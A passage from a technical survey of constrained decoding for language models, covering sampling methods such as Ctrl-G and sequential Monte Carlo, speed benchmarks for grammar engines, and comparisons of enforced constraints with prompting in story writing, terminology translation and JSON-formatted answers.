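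Ctrl-G was also tested with TULU2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on continuing stories and filling gaps in them. The new text had to include given phrases, keep to a given length, or both. An output counted as satisfactory if it met these requirements and human judges rated its quality above 3 out of 5. For continuations, 92% of Ctrl-G's outputs were satisfactory, against 56% for GPT-4, which received the requirements as instructions. For gaps, the figures were 79% and 24%. The judges rated GPT-4's continuations higher for quality, at 4.40 against 4.08.

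These scores don't measure how closely the output followed the target distribution. In the story test, Ctrl-G generated 128 texts for each task and returned the one with the highest probability under the language model, so it was using sampling to search for one good text.

Later work improves the simpler model or supports more kinds of constraints. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) adapts the hidden Markov model to the text written so far. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds a stack so constraints can include nested structures. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) covers constraints expressed as nondeterministic automata.

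### Weighting several texts against each other

Sequential Monte Carlo, a general statistical method, keeps masking but corrects for its effect on the output's probabilities. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models, using about as much computation as beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed it for constraints such as the grammar of a programming language.

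The program writes several texts in parallel, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, sampled with a mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by $\alpha_t$, the combined probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then make the weights equal again.

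The weights cancel the division by $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T$ that masking introduces. A text that met the constraint only because the mask forced an improbable token gets a low weight, and step 3 tends to replace it with a copy of one with a higher weight. Loula and colleagues carry out step 3 only when the weights have become very uneven.

In the two-token example, ten particles would typically include nine that begin with *a* and one that begins with *b*. After the second token, each "ax" has weight 0.01 and "bx" has weight 1. The share of "ax" is then 0.09/1.09, or 8.3%, which is exactly right. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten particles begins with *b*, and then every output is "ax". If the program returns one particle drawn in proportion to the final weights, the overall chance of "ax" depends on the number of particles:

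| Particles | Chance of returning "ax" |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same as masking) | 90% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 10% |
| Target | 8.3% |

The output approaches the target distribution as the number of particles grows, but the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the distribution that masking produces.

Loula and colleagues used ten particles in their main experiments. Compared with masking alone, the weights raised accuracy in writing database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, and the average drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. The weights made no significant difference in a third task, formally stating the goal of a planning problem. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest. Running additional checks on the partial text, such as simulating a plan, helped more in most tasks.

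To compute $\alpha_t$, the decoder must know which tokens are allowed. This is fast for a finite automaton but slow if the constraint is an arbitrary program that has to test each of 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling avoids most of the tests. It draws a token from the model's ordinary distribution and tests it. If the token fails, the sampler removes it and draws again from the rest. The first token to pass has the same distribution as a token drawn with a full mask.

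To estimate $\alpha_t$, the program continues drawing until a second token passes, then computes

$$\hat{\alpha}_t = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1},$$

where ψ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and *n* is the total number of rejections. After *a* in the two-token example, the true value is 0.01. In 99% of cases the program first draws *y*, rejects it, and then draws *x* twice, for an estimate of (1 − 0.99)/2 = 0.005. In 0.99% of cases it draws *x*, *y* and *x*, for an estimate of 0.5. In the remaining 0.01% it draws *x* twice and the estimate is 1. Single estimates are poor, but their average is exactly 0.01. Sequential Monte Carlo needs only this property to converge to the target.

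On a task of writing strings that match complex patterns, the sampler was about 50 times as fast as a full mask and equally accurate. Adding the weights, with five particles, produced these changes:

| Task | Score without weights (%) | Score with weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in JSON format | 78.1 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| Database queries | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Molecules | 56.8 | 56.8 |
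| Pattern matching | 99.3 | 99.0 |

The last two tasks showed no gain, and their test allowed a token only if the text could still reach an acceptable ending. The other tasks used looser tests, so a text could reach a dead end, where no valid ending was possible. Much of the gain on those tasks may therefore come from abandoning dead ends, and less from restoring the model's relative probabilities among valid texts.

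Dang and colleagues combine sequential Monte Carlo with a hidden Markov model, which guides the choice of each new token. This guidance reduces the number of particles needed, and the particle weights correct the hidden Markov model's errors. With only one particle, there are no others to replace it, so the weights cannot correct a bad estimate. On database queries, the guided method did worse than ordinary masking with one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) but better with eight (69.1% against 67.2%).

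### Making the constraint easier to satisfy

Masking changes little if the model already gives most of its probability to allowed tokens. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model therefore writes an unconstrained draft, then writes a second version under the constraint with the draft in view. If the draft already contains the answer, the required format is a more probable continuation, so $\alpha_t$ is closer to 1. The target distribution also changes, because the model's probabilities now depend on the draft.

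*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model itself, using reinforcement learning to adapt it to the constraint. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the scores of greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points. On two of the tasks, the retrained model matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo that generated ten times as much text. Training rewards outputs that are probable given the input and from which a model could reconstruct the input. The method is meant to produce better single answers, not to reproduce the original model's distribution.

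## How much constraints slow down decoding

A constraint can slow decoding in three ways. Before the first token, a program compiles the word list or pattern into an automaton and often prepares its token masks. At each step, the program looks up or computes the mask. Some methods also run the model on many hypotheses instead of one.

A mask is enough to enforce forbidden words and permitted vocabularies, so they mostly cause the first two kinds of slowdown. Required words also cause the third, because the search needs extra hypotheses. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), while compilation and mask computation usually run on the central processor (CPU).

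### Running the model on more hypotheses

A GPU can extend several texts together faster than one after another. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for the model Llama-3.1 8B on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A decoding step took 6.2 milliseconds for one text and 9.0 milliseconds for 16 texts processed together. A search with 16 hypotheses would therefore make a single user wait about 45% longer, not counting the search's own bookkeeping. But a company with many users could serve 16 of them in the same time.

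In 2018, Post and Vilar reported that dynamic beam allocation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence on a V100 GPU, or 1.4 seconds on the older K80. They used a beam of ten and translated one sentence at a time. The time didn't grow with the number of required words because the beam size was fixed. Grid search with one place per beam took about as long when it had ten or more beams, but its translations scored 25.6 BLEU, compared with 26.7 for dynamic beam allocation.

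Dynamic allocation still took about three times as long as unconstrained decoding. If both used the same beam size, extra hypotheses can't explain the difference, so much of it must come from listing the candidates, sorting them into banks and dividing the beam. Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting*, reorganised this work as operations on whole arrays. Their version can process several sentences together, and it raised throughput fivefold when decoding with required words.

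Papay and Klinger published newer timings in September 2026. These are the average times for a one-sentence story with five required words, written by TinyLlama:

| Search | Beams | Seconds per story |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 6 | 21.23 |
| Fair grid | 6 | 21.99 |
| State-based | 32 | 46.59 |

State-based search used more than five times as many beams as grid search but took only 2.2 times as long, presumably because the GPU processed many hypotheses in parallel. A straight line through the two results gives a fixed time of about 15 seconds plus one second per beam. By this rough estimate, ten required words would take 26 seconds with grid search and 17 minutes with state-based search. The 17-minute figure is probably too low, since a GPU can process only so many hypotheses at once.

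On CommonGen, with Llama-3.1 8B, grid search took 214.65 seconds per sentence and fair grid search took 208.48. At the speed Dong and colleagues measured for a model of the same size, it could generate more than 34,000 tokens of ordinary text in 215 seconds, though this comparison is rough because the hardware and software may have differed. The extra calculation in fair grid search adds little time, taking 0.57 seconds for the random words and one or two seconds for CommonGen (the published figures are inconsistent).

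### How Control-DAG loses its speed advantage

The main advantage of DA-T5, the graph model behind Control-DAG, is its speed. Chen and colleagues measured how much of that speed remains after the constraints are added. They processed one input at a time, using an A100 GPU for the dialogue set and a V100 for DART. The times below are in minutes and seconds, averaged over three runs.

| Model and search | Dialogue set | DART |
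|---|---|---|
| T5, greedy | 13:30 | 24:50 |
| T5, beam search | 16:05 | 30:53 |
| T5, beam search with required names | 22:15 | 33:10 |
| DA-T5, shortest path | 3:04 | 3:49 |
| Shortest path with required names | 5:16 | 9:39 |
| Shortest path with vocabulary constraint | 4:18 | 10:38 |
| Shortest path with length control | 3:31 | 5:26 |
| Control-DAG (all three) | 13:14 | 24:03 |

Without constraints, DA-T5 is 4.4 times as fast as greedy T5 on the dialogue set and 6.5 times as fast on DART. With all three constraints, it finishes only 16 seconds earlier than greedy T5 on the dialogue set and 47 seconds earlier on DART, so the constraints remove about 97% and 96% of the time saved, respectively.

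The constraints also add more time together than separately. On the dialogue set, the increases for the individual constraints add up to 3:53, but the full system takes 10:10 longer than the unconstrained search. On DART, the figures are 14:16 and 20:14. A likely reason is that each intersection enlarges the automaton that the next step has to process. The length search, which is fast on the original graph, then has to work through a much larger automaton.

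Chen and colleagues report that Control-DAG is 1.7 times as fast as T5 with constrained beam search on the dialogue set and 1.4 times as fast on DART. That comparison makes sense if every response must contain its required names. However, greedy T5 missed only 0.49% of the required values on the dialogue set, and its text scored much higher on BLEURT (69.7 against 60.0). An operator could run greedy T5, check each response and use constrained beam search only for those that fail. If one response in a hundred failed, rerunning those would add about 13 seconds to the 13:30.

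Chen and colleagues wrote Control-DAG's graph conversion and length search in Python, and expect a C version to be faster. However, processing one input at a time probably favours Control-DAG over T5. T5 would speed up a lot if it processed many inputs together, but Control-DAG would still have to build and search a separate automaton for each one.

### Computing the mask at each step

The simplest way to compute a mask is to test every token in the inventory at every step. Dong and colleagues tried this for JSON, a data format whose nested brackets require an automaton with a stack. Computing the mask took 65.8 milliseconds per token, about ten times as long as running the model.

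XGrammar checks most tokens against the format's rules in advance. For JSON and Llama 3.1, the current position in the rules is enough to accept or reject more than 99% of the 128,000 tokens. Only 1,134 depend on which brackets are still open, and a further check on what can follow each rule reduces these to 120. With these and other improvements, computing a mask, which marks the permitted tokens, took 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so the user rarely has to wait for it. On the H100, the JSON constraint raised the time per step from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for one text and from 9.0 to 9.2 milliseconds for 16 at once.

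Matching text against a word list doesn't require a stack, so a program can prepare all its masks in advance, but memory may then become the limit. With one bit per token, a mask for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 16 kilobytes, so 100,000 states would need 1.6 gigabytes. Xu and Bouyarmane avoid this by storing only the allowed tokens at each node of their prefix tree, which takes 8 megabytes for a list of 100,000 strings.

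Three groups have published mask times for XGrammar, and two of them also tested llguidance, another open-source engine. Xu and Bouyarmane tested closed lists. Li and colleagues tested parser stack classification, their method, which prepares every mask in advance, even for formats that need a stack. Times are in microseconds per token, and the last column gives each group's new method.

| Measured by | Constraint | XGrammar | llguidance | New method |
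|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | JSON | under 40 | not tested | XGrammar itself |
| Xu and Bouyarmane, August 2026 | one of 1,000 strings | 5.8 | 85 | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | JSON with a fixed set of fields | 26,258 | 73 | 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Java programs | 309,514 | 1,352 | 2.4 |

XGrammar's two JSON results differ by a factor of more than 600. The tests used different data formats, software versions and processors, so one published figure is a poor guide to an engine's speed on another task. Each group also found its own method to be the fastest.

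For a single user, even 85 microseconds is only about 1% of a model step. The delay matters more on a busy server, because requests share each model step but each needs its own mask. For 128 simultaneous requests and a model step of about ten milliseconds, Xu and Bouyarmane report mask times of 3.7 milliseconds with llguidance, 0.8 with XGrammar and 0.01 with their prefix tree. Li and colleagues also found the largest slowdowns with small models and many simultaneous requests.

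Measurements of whole systems in 2026 show moderate slowdowns. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that their engine slowed function calling by at most 6% compared with unconstrained decoding on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. *Decode-Time Grammars* reports that constraints that change as the text grows reduced throughput by an average of 17.3%, with losses of 11% to 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18% to 30% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In the same tests, the new system's throughput was 14% lower than XGrammar's, which implies that XGrammar alone reduced throughput by about 4%.

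Another option is to move the prefix tree from the CPU to the processor that runs the model. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) does this for systems that retrieve an item by generating its eight-token code. With 100,000 permitted codes, the method added 0.023 milliseconds per step, compared with 27 milliseconds for a prefix tree on the CPU. With ten million codes, the method added 0.034 milliseconds.

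### When a constraint makes decoding faster

A constraint saves time when it leaves only one possible continuation. If the output so far is "medical_cod" and the prefix tree allows only "ing" next, the program can add "ing" without using the model to choose it. The model still has to process the added tokens, but it can process several in one pass.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) measures this effect with Qwen3.5-2B on six JSON formats, writing one text at a time:

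| Method | Tokens per second | Share of tokens added without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 137 | 0% |
| llguidance, masks only | 103 | 0% |
| llguidance, adding forced text | 143 | 28% |
| The paper's own engine, STCON | 173 | 31% |

Masks alone lowered the speed by a quarter, but adding forced text more than made up for the loss. Most of the gain comes from JSON's fixed field names and punctuation. Ordinary prose with a permitted vocabulary would gain much less, because many different words can usually come next.

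Constraints can also speed up decoding by making answers shorter. Xu and Bouyarmane had Qwen3-8B choose one of 1,000 tools, with 256 requests at a time on an A100. Decoding with their prefix tree completed 219 requests per second, with answers averaging 3.2 tokens. Unconstrained decoding completed only 104 because its answers averaged 8.7 tokens.

### Compiling the constraint

Compilation time matters mainly when each request has its own constraint, such as the names in a booking, and hardly matters when thousands of requests use the same word list. Koo and colleagues compared their automaton method with Outlines, an early constrained-decoding library, on the same workstation. Outlines took tens of seconds to compile a JSON constraint and a few seconds for simpler patterns. Their method took a few milliseconds for JSON and a fraction of a millisecond for the simpler patterns.

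Koo and colleagues' system compiled five kinds of constraint 6,850 to 13,400 times faster than the system they compared it with. It also computed masks faster, usually by a factor of 24 to 34, but they consider this unimportant because both systems needed only microseconds per step. The faster compilation matters more, since a service no longer has to prepare its constraints in advance.

Preparing more in advance makes each later step faster, but it delays the first token. Parser stack classification is an extreme case. On average, it took 28 seconds to prepare a JSON format for Llama 3, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL. Li and colleagues calculate that, with a one-billion-parameter model, the time saved makes up for the preparation after 25 seconds of decoding for JSON and 47 minutes for SQL. A provider can also prepare a common format once and share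 the result.

XGrammar-2 prepares many masks only when they are first needed, rather than in advance. In one test, this alone cut preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Also reusing parts that different constraints share and storing repeated patterns compactly reduced preparation time to 5 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds. For function calls, where each request may offer different tools, XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds to compile the constraints, while XGrammar took more than 1,000.

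Slow compilation can limit a whole server's throughput. In the test with 1,000 tools, XGrammar completed only 7.5 requests per second, one twenty-ninth of the prefix tree's rate. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute this to both slower mask computation and the way XGrammar connects to vLLM, the program that served the model. Judging by their own figures, the masks probably contributed little. At 7.5 requests per second, each request takes up 133 milliseconds. Computing its masks takes about 0.02 milliseconds, but compiling a list of 1,000 tools takes 75 milliseconds. If vLLM compiled the list again for every request, as their description suggests, compilation would account for more than half of the 133 milliseconds.

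### What software and hosted services allow

Constrained beam search is harder to add to a modern server than a token mask. A mask changes only the probabilities for one text, so it works with sampling and with any number of simultaneous requests. Beam search has to compare and discard hypotheses at every step, and the number of hypotheses varies from request to request unless the search uses dynamic allocation.

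These searches also don't work with sampling. Hugging Face tells users of its constrained beam search to turn sampling off. Someone who wants varied texts that all contain the same required words needs a sampling method, such as Ctrl-G or sequential Monte Carlo.

Constrained beam search used to be part of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library. It is now a separate add-on, and users must explicitly allow Transformers to download and run the add-on's code. The add-on's page showed 18 downloads in one month. Group beam search, a method for producing varied outputs, also became an add-on, according to the forum thread *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*. One person replying there suggests keeping a local copy of the code, which lets an organisation inspect it and avoid downloading it at run time.

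The large commercial services offer constraints on data formats, including closed lists of permitted values. Xu and Bouyarmane took the limits on the length of these lists from the providers' documentation in February and March 2026. OpenAI allowed up to 1,000 values, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Anthropic stopped compiling after 180 seconds, which Xu and Bouyarmane estimate allows a few hundred values.

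A developer can force an exact name into one field by making it the only permitted value, but this doesn't put the name into a free-text message in another field. To require it there, the developer needs a constrained search or a sampling method like Ctrl-G. Both need access to the model's probabilities at every step, which in practice usually means running an open-weight model.

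## Enforcing constraints compared with instructing the model

The simplest alternative to constrained decoding is to list the required or permitted words in the prompt. An ordinary program then checks the output, and if the check fails, the model generates another text. This works with any hosted model because the program needs only the finished text, not token probabilities. If the program withholds every text that fails, the procedure is sound in the sense defined earlier, but it may never produce an acceptable text.

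### What a 99.9% success rate leaves

If 99.9% of outputs meet the constraint, a million outputs contain 1,000 failures. How many of these remain after retries depends on why they failed. Suppose request *i* fails with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent of each other. After *n* attempts, the expected number of requests still without an acceptable output is

$$\sum_i p_i^{\,n}.$$

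For a given average failure rate, this sum is smallest when all requests are equally difficult. In practice some are harder than others, for example because they contain an unusual name. All three cases below start with 1,000 failures in a million requests:

| Which requests fail | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request, with probability 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 hard requests, each with probability 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
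| The same 1,000 requests every time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second case, the expected number of failures falls below one after eleven attempts. An operator can rerun the failed requests to see which case fits best. If many more than 0.1% of them fail again, the first row is too optimistic.

With greedy decoding, the same prompt produces the same text, so a retry can succeed only if the prompt changes. The program therefore usually adds the errors it found to the next prompt.

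A success rate measured per word can be much higher than one measured per text. If 99.9% of words are on the permitted list and errors are independent, only about 55% of 600-word stories contain no forbidden word (0.999⁶⁰⁰).

### Stories for language learners

In *SRS-Stories*, Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested instructions and enforcement on a task with both required and permitted words. Their system writes stories for people who learn vocabulary with a spaced repetition system, a flashcard program that schedules each word for review before the learner is likely to forget it. Each story may use only words the learner knows, plus ten new ones, and each new word should appear at least three times.

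The experiments simulated learners who knew every word up to a certain level and had to learn ten random words from the next level. For English and Chinese, the levels came from published word lists. For Polish, Kamzela and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in Wikipedia. The model was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and each result averages 200 stories per level.

The study compared three ways of prompting for the story. Simple prompting asks for a story of 500 to 750 words that uses each new word three times. Planning first asks for titles and an outline, and examples first asks for a sample sentence for each new word. After each method, a program reduced the story's words to their dictionary forms, looked them up and gave the model a list of unknown words to replace. It repeated this five times. Further rounds achieved little, so the remaining errors were not independent from one retry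 to the next.

For comparison, Kamzela and colleagues used Hugging Face's constrained beam search to force the new words and its blocking setting to exclude unwanted token sequences. These are the results for English at B1, the lower intermediate level of the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 to C2. Another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, rated the stories from 1 to 5.

| Method | Unknown words (%) | New words included (%) | Average uses of each new word | Grammar | Coherence |
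|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | 6.71 | 94.90 | 1.46 | 3.22 | 3.82 |
| Simple prompting | 0.64 | 95.40 | 1.92 | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Planning | 0.52 | 96.35 | 2.68 | 3.98 | 4.17 |
| Examples first | 0.46 | 95.25 | 1.42 | 4.08 | 4.11 |

(For planning, the main table in the paper prints 0.01% unknown words. The detailed results give 0.52%, and the main table seems to have printed a rounded fraction as a percentage.)

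Instructions did better on nearly every measure but didn't meet the constraints. With an unknown-word rate of 0.64%, a 578-word story still has three or four unknown words, and no method reached three uses per new word. The new words did appear 3.29 times on average when only three of the ten words were new and the other seven were for review.

The baseline is a weak test of enforcement. A correct token automaton would block every unknown word, whereas blocking token sequences still allows the same word to be spelled with other tokens. A working constrained search should also include every required word, not 95% of them. Kamzela and colleagues print the prompts for their own methods but none for the baseline, so it's unclear how much information about the task the model received.

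Human judges gave a more mixed verdict than the model did. Twenty people who had learned the language of the stories to fluency rated 50 stories from each method:

| Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Interest | Use of the new words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, constrained beam search | 3.56 | 3.96 | 3.23 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| English, simple prompting | 4.08 | 3.92 | 2.94 | 3.88 | 3.08 |
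| Polish, simple prompting | 3.78 | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Chinese, simple prompting | 4.68 | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.40 | 4.16 |

For English, only the differences in grammar and word use are statistically significant, and the difference in word use is very large. Constrained beam search included nearly all the new words but sometimes just listed them. Its score of 1.24 is close to the 1.10 that judges gave a control story with none of the words in it.

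Rewriting to satisfy one constraint can break another. Kamzela and colleagues compared the plain list of unknown words with two alternatives, asking the model for synonyms first and highlighting the unknown words in the text. Each cell gives the percentage of unknown words, then the percentage of new words included, averaged over three levels:

| Language | Plain list | Synonyms first | Highlighting |
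|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52, 95.2 | 4.00, 88.7 | 3.11, 59.8 |
| Polish | 0.34, 88.6 | 2.32, 65.9 | 3.45, 60.5 |
| Chinese | 1.72, 18.9 | 7.29, 79.6 | 6.23, 78.2 |

In Chinese, the plain list removed most unknown words but also four fifths of the words the story was supposed to teach. The high human rating for word use in Chinese was therefore probably given to stories rewritten in another way. The prompts told the model to keep the new words, but even the paper's sample English story lacks four of its ten: "imagine", "reluctant", "tuition" and "unexpectedly". A woman's friends in that story are "initially uncertain to support her idea", where an earlier draft presumably had "reluctant".

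Results also vary between models. With simple prompting and the plain list, Llama included 95.2% of the new English words, Qwen2.5 72B included 74.6%, and Aya 23 35B included 33.5%.

### Required words and reading level

Word lists are only one way to control difficulty. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) asked GPT-4o for Arabic essays at each CEFR level, with prompts that varied in detail. They measured more than 40 features of the essays, such as sentence length and the number of adjectives, and compared the averages for each level with those of existing graded essays. A separate model predicted how hard the texts were to read. In both columns, 1 means the pattern across levels matches perfectly.

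| Prompt | Match in language features | Match in predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Level | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Level and sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Level and required words | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Level, structure and required words | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Requiring certain words improved the match in predicted difficulty more than naming the level alone, but made the language less typical of that level. Rabih and colleagues suggest that the model built its sentences around the words it had to include. Their abstract attributes the score of 0.91 to the prompt with word constraints, but in the detailed results it belongs to the prompt about sentence structure.

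This study did not force the model to use the words, so some awkwardness comes from requiring them, regardless of how a system imposes the requirement. The scores compare averages over many essays, so they don't show that each essay suits its level.

### Glossary terms that need different endings

Instructions have a clear advantage when a word's form depends on the sentence. Glossaries list dictionary forms, but in languages such as Czech and Finnish most sentences need a different ending. In an example from *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, the glossary entry is "radikální" ("radical"), but the Czech sentence needs the comparative "radikálnější", so a decoder that forces the exact entry produces a grammatical error.

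The paper measured this on European Parliament debates, using terms from the official glossary and Hu and colleagues' faster version of dynamic beam allocation.

| Form in the reference translation | Terms forced? | Term present in any form (%) | Term in the same form as the reference (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form | No | 79.7 | 69.3 | 36.4 |
| Dictionary form | Yes | 97.3 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
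| Another form | No | 81.3 | 63.1 | 36.4 |
| Another form | Yes | 94.7 | 26.0 | 30.6 |

When the reference used a different form of the term, forcing the term made it more likely to appear but much less likely to have the ending used in the reference. BLEU fell by 5.8 points.

The remedy in 2021 was to train the translation model with constraints in its input. Each input consisted of an English sentence, a separator, and the dictionary forms of some words from its Czech translation. The translation itself kept the correct endings, so the model learned to include the words and inflect them. At first, a model trained with terms from a dictionary listed in nearly every input translated poorly without them, scoring only 16.5 BLEU compared with 32.0 for an ordinary model. Leaving half of the training sentences without listed terms raised the score to 31.7.

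On the parliamentary test, a model trained on dictionary forms included 95.6% of the terms and scored 38.9 BLEU, compared with 38.2 for the ordinary model. A manual check of 100 outputs where the term was missing or differed in form from the reference found no wrong endings, and 92 used the term correctly in a differently worded sentence. For a model trained to copy fixed forms, 46 of 100 such outputs had the wrong ending. But training is a soft constraint, and the model trained on dictionary forms still missed about one term in 25.

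A decoder can instead accept any common form of the term. Hauhio and Friberg did this in 2024 and compared the results with those of general-purpose language models given the terms in their prompts. A professional translator judged every sentence. "Adapted input" means the program also changed the source sentence to make the required term easier to produce.

| Test | Method | Terms present (%) | Acceptable sentences (%) | Sentences with a misused term (%) |
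|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires, English to Finnish | No constraint | 22.4 | 32.9 | 0 |
| | Enforced | 100 | 55.3 | 9.4 |
| | Enforced, adapted input | 100 | 60.0 | 2.4 |
| | Poro, instructed | 83.6 | 52.9 | 2.4 |
| Parliament, Finnish to English | No constraint | 49.5 | 67.8 | 0.8 |
| | Enforced | 98.3 | 56.4 | 15.0 |
| | Enforced, adapted input | 98.3 | 60.6 | 10.8 |
| | Mixtral, instructed | 82.8 | 66.1 | 0.6 |

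Enforcement helped with the forest-fire terms, most of which the translation model didn't produce by itself. It lowered quality on the parliamentary terms, where the model already translated well and the vocabulary was less suited to enforcement.

The two approaches also fail differently. The instructed models left out about one term in six, but Hauhio and Friberg suggest that the models often used an acceptable synonym when the term was hard to fit in. The enforced search inserted the term anyway, sometimes in the wrong place, and did not finish three parliamentary sentences within the two-minute limit. The comparison isn't entirely fair to enforcement, because the enforced search used a dedicated translation model, while the instructed systems were large language models.

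Most recent work on glossaries relies on instructions or training. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), which describes fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 systems, criticizes strict methods for applying a term even when it spoils the sentence. The task, part of the annual WMT machine translation competition, was to translate English texts about information technology into German, Spanish and Russian. Thirteen teams entered 20 systems. Di Rosa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization*, lists their main strategies as prompting, fine-tuning, correcting a first draft and choosing among several candidates.

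Using the correct terms doesn't guarantee a good translation. The top-ranked entry used 99.1% of the terms correctly and scored 71.0 on chrF, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference in its sequences of characters and words. Another entry used 99.2% of the terms correctly but scored only 61.7.

Di Rosa ran a commercial system on the same test data after the competition. The system uses separate prompts to analyse the text, translate it, edit the draft and review the result, and it includes the glossary in each translation or correction step. The basic version used 93.9% of the terms correctly. More forceful instructions to use the terms raised this to 97.5%, and a final review by GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting raised it to 99.4%. Translation quality did not fall, as chrF was 74.7 for the first version and 75.0 for the last. But term accuracy fell to 71.5% when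 the system received the terms for a whole batch of sentences together, so accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt presents the terms.

At 99.4% accuracy, a million terms would still include 6,000 errors. The system uses about four times as many tokens as a single model. Di Rosa reports that the extra tokens are worthwhile because human editors spend 40% to 60% less time correcting terms.

### Does enforcement make answers less accurate?

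Several studies since 2024 have found that language models answer questions less accurately when they must follow a strict format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argued in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) that most of the apparent loss comes from comparing different prompts and formats.

Their theoretical argument assumes that a question has a single correct answer and that the constraint permits it. At each step, masking divides that answer's probability by the combined probability of the allowed tokens, which is never greater than one. The correct answer therefore can't become less probable, and it becomes more probable if the mask blocks any token the model might have chosen instead.

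The argument assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, so a constraint that leaves no room for reasoning can still do harm. That may be why Xu and Bouyarmane's prefix tree lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 150 categories until they let the model reason first. The argument also doesn't extend to stories or translations, which have no single correct version. Forcing a word into a text can replace a good sentence with a worse one, as T5's BLEU loss in Control-DAG's comparison showed.

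Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models and used an eleventh to extract answers. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It either wrote both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, or reasoned freely and put only the answer in JSON. The versions that enforced the format also required the answer to have exactly four letters.

| Accuracy (%) | All in JSON | All in JSON, enforced | Free reasoning, then JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON, enforced |
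|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

With the same format, enforcement raised accuracy in both cases. The 51.6-point difference between the second and third columns for Llama3-8B is not the effect of enforcement alone, because the format also differs.

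The zeros in the first column exaggerate the benefit of enforcement, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, which a simple program could have removed. Qwen3-4B provides a cleaner test on a version with eight names, where it wrote valid JSON every time without enforcement. Enforcing only the format changed its accuracy from 15.3% to 15.8%. With free reasoning and the same enforcement, it scored 22.8%, so the format of the reasoning affected accuracy much more than the mask did.

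When models could reason freely, most of the gain came from restricting the answer's length. Llama3-8B's accuracy was 53.6% with only the format enforced, and requiring four letters as well raised it by 17.4 points to 71.0%. In one output, a model correctly listed the letters "o, y, a, a" but answered "oya". The length constraint ruled out that answer, and the model wrote "oyaa" instead.

Constraints on the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

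### Using the prompt and the constraint together

Enforcement works best when the prompt asks for what the constraint permits. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by having models label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". When the decoder allowed only those two words, accuracy was the same as without a constraint, or slightly higher. When the prompt still asked for those words but the decoder allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points in the four models tested.

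In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared instructing the model, enforcing constraints and doing both on multiple-choice questions. They first disrupted the prompts with small spacing changes, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.1% to 34.3% and Gemma 3 1B's from 43.0% to zero.

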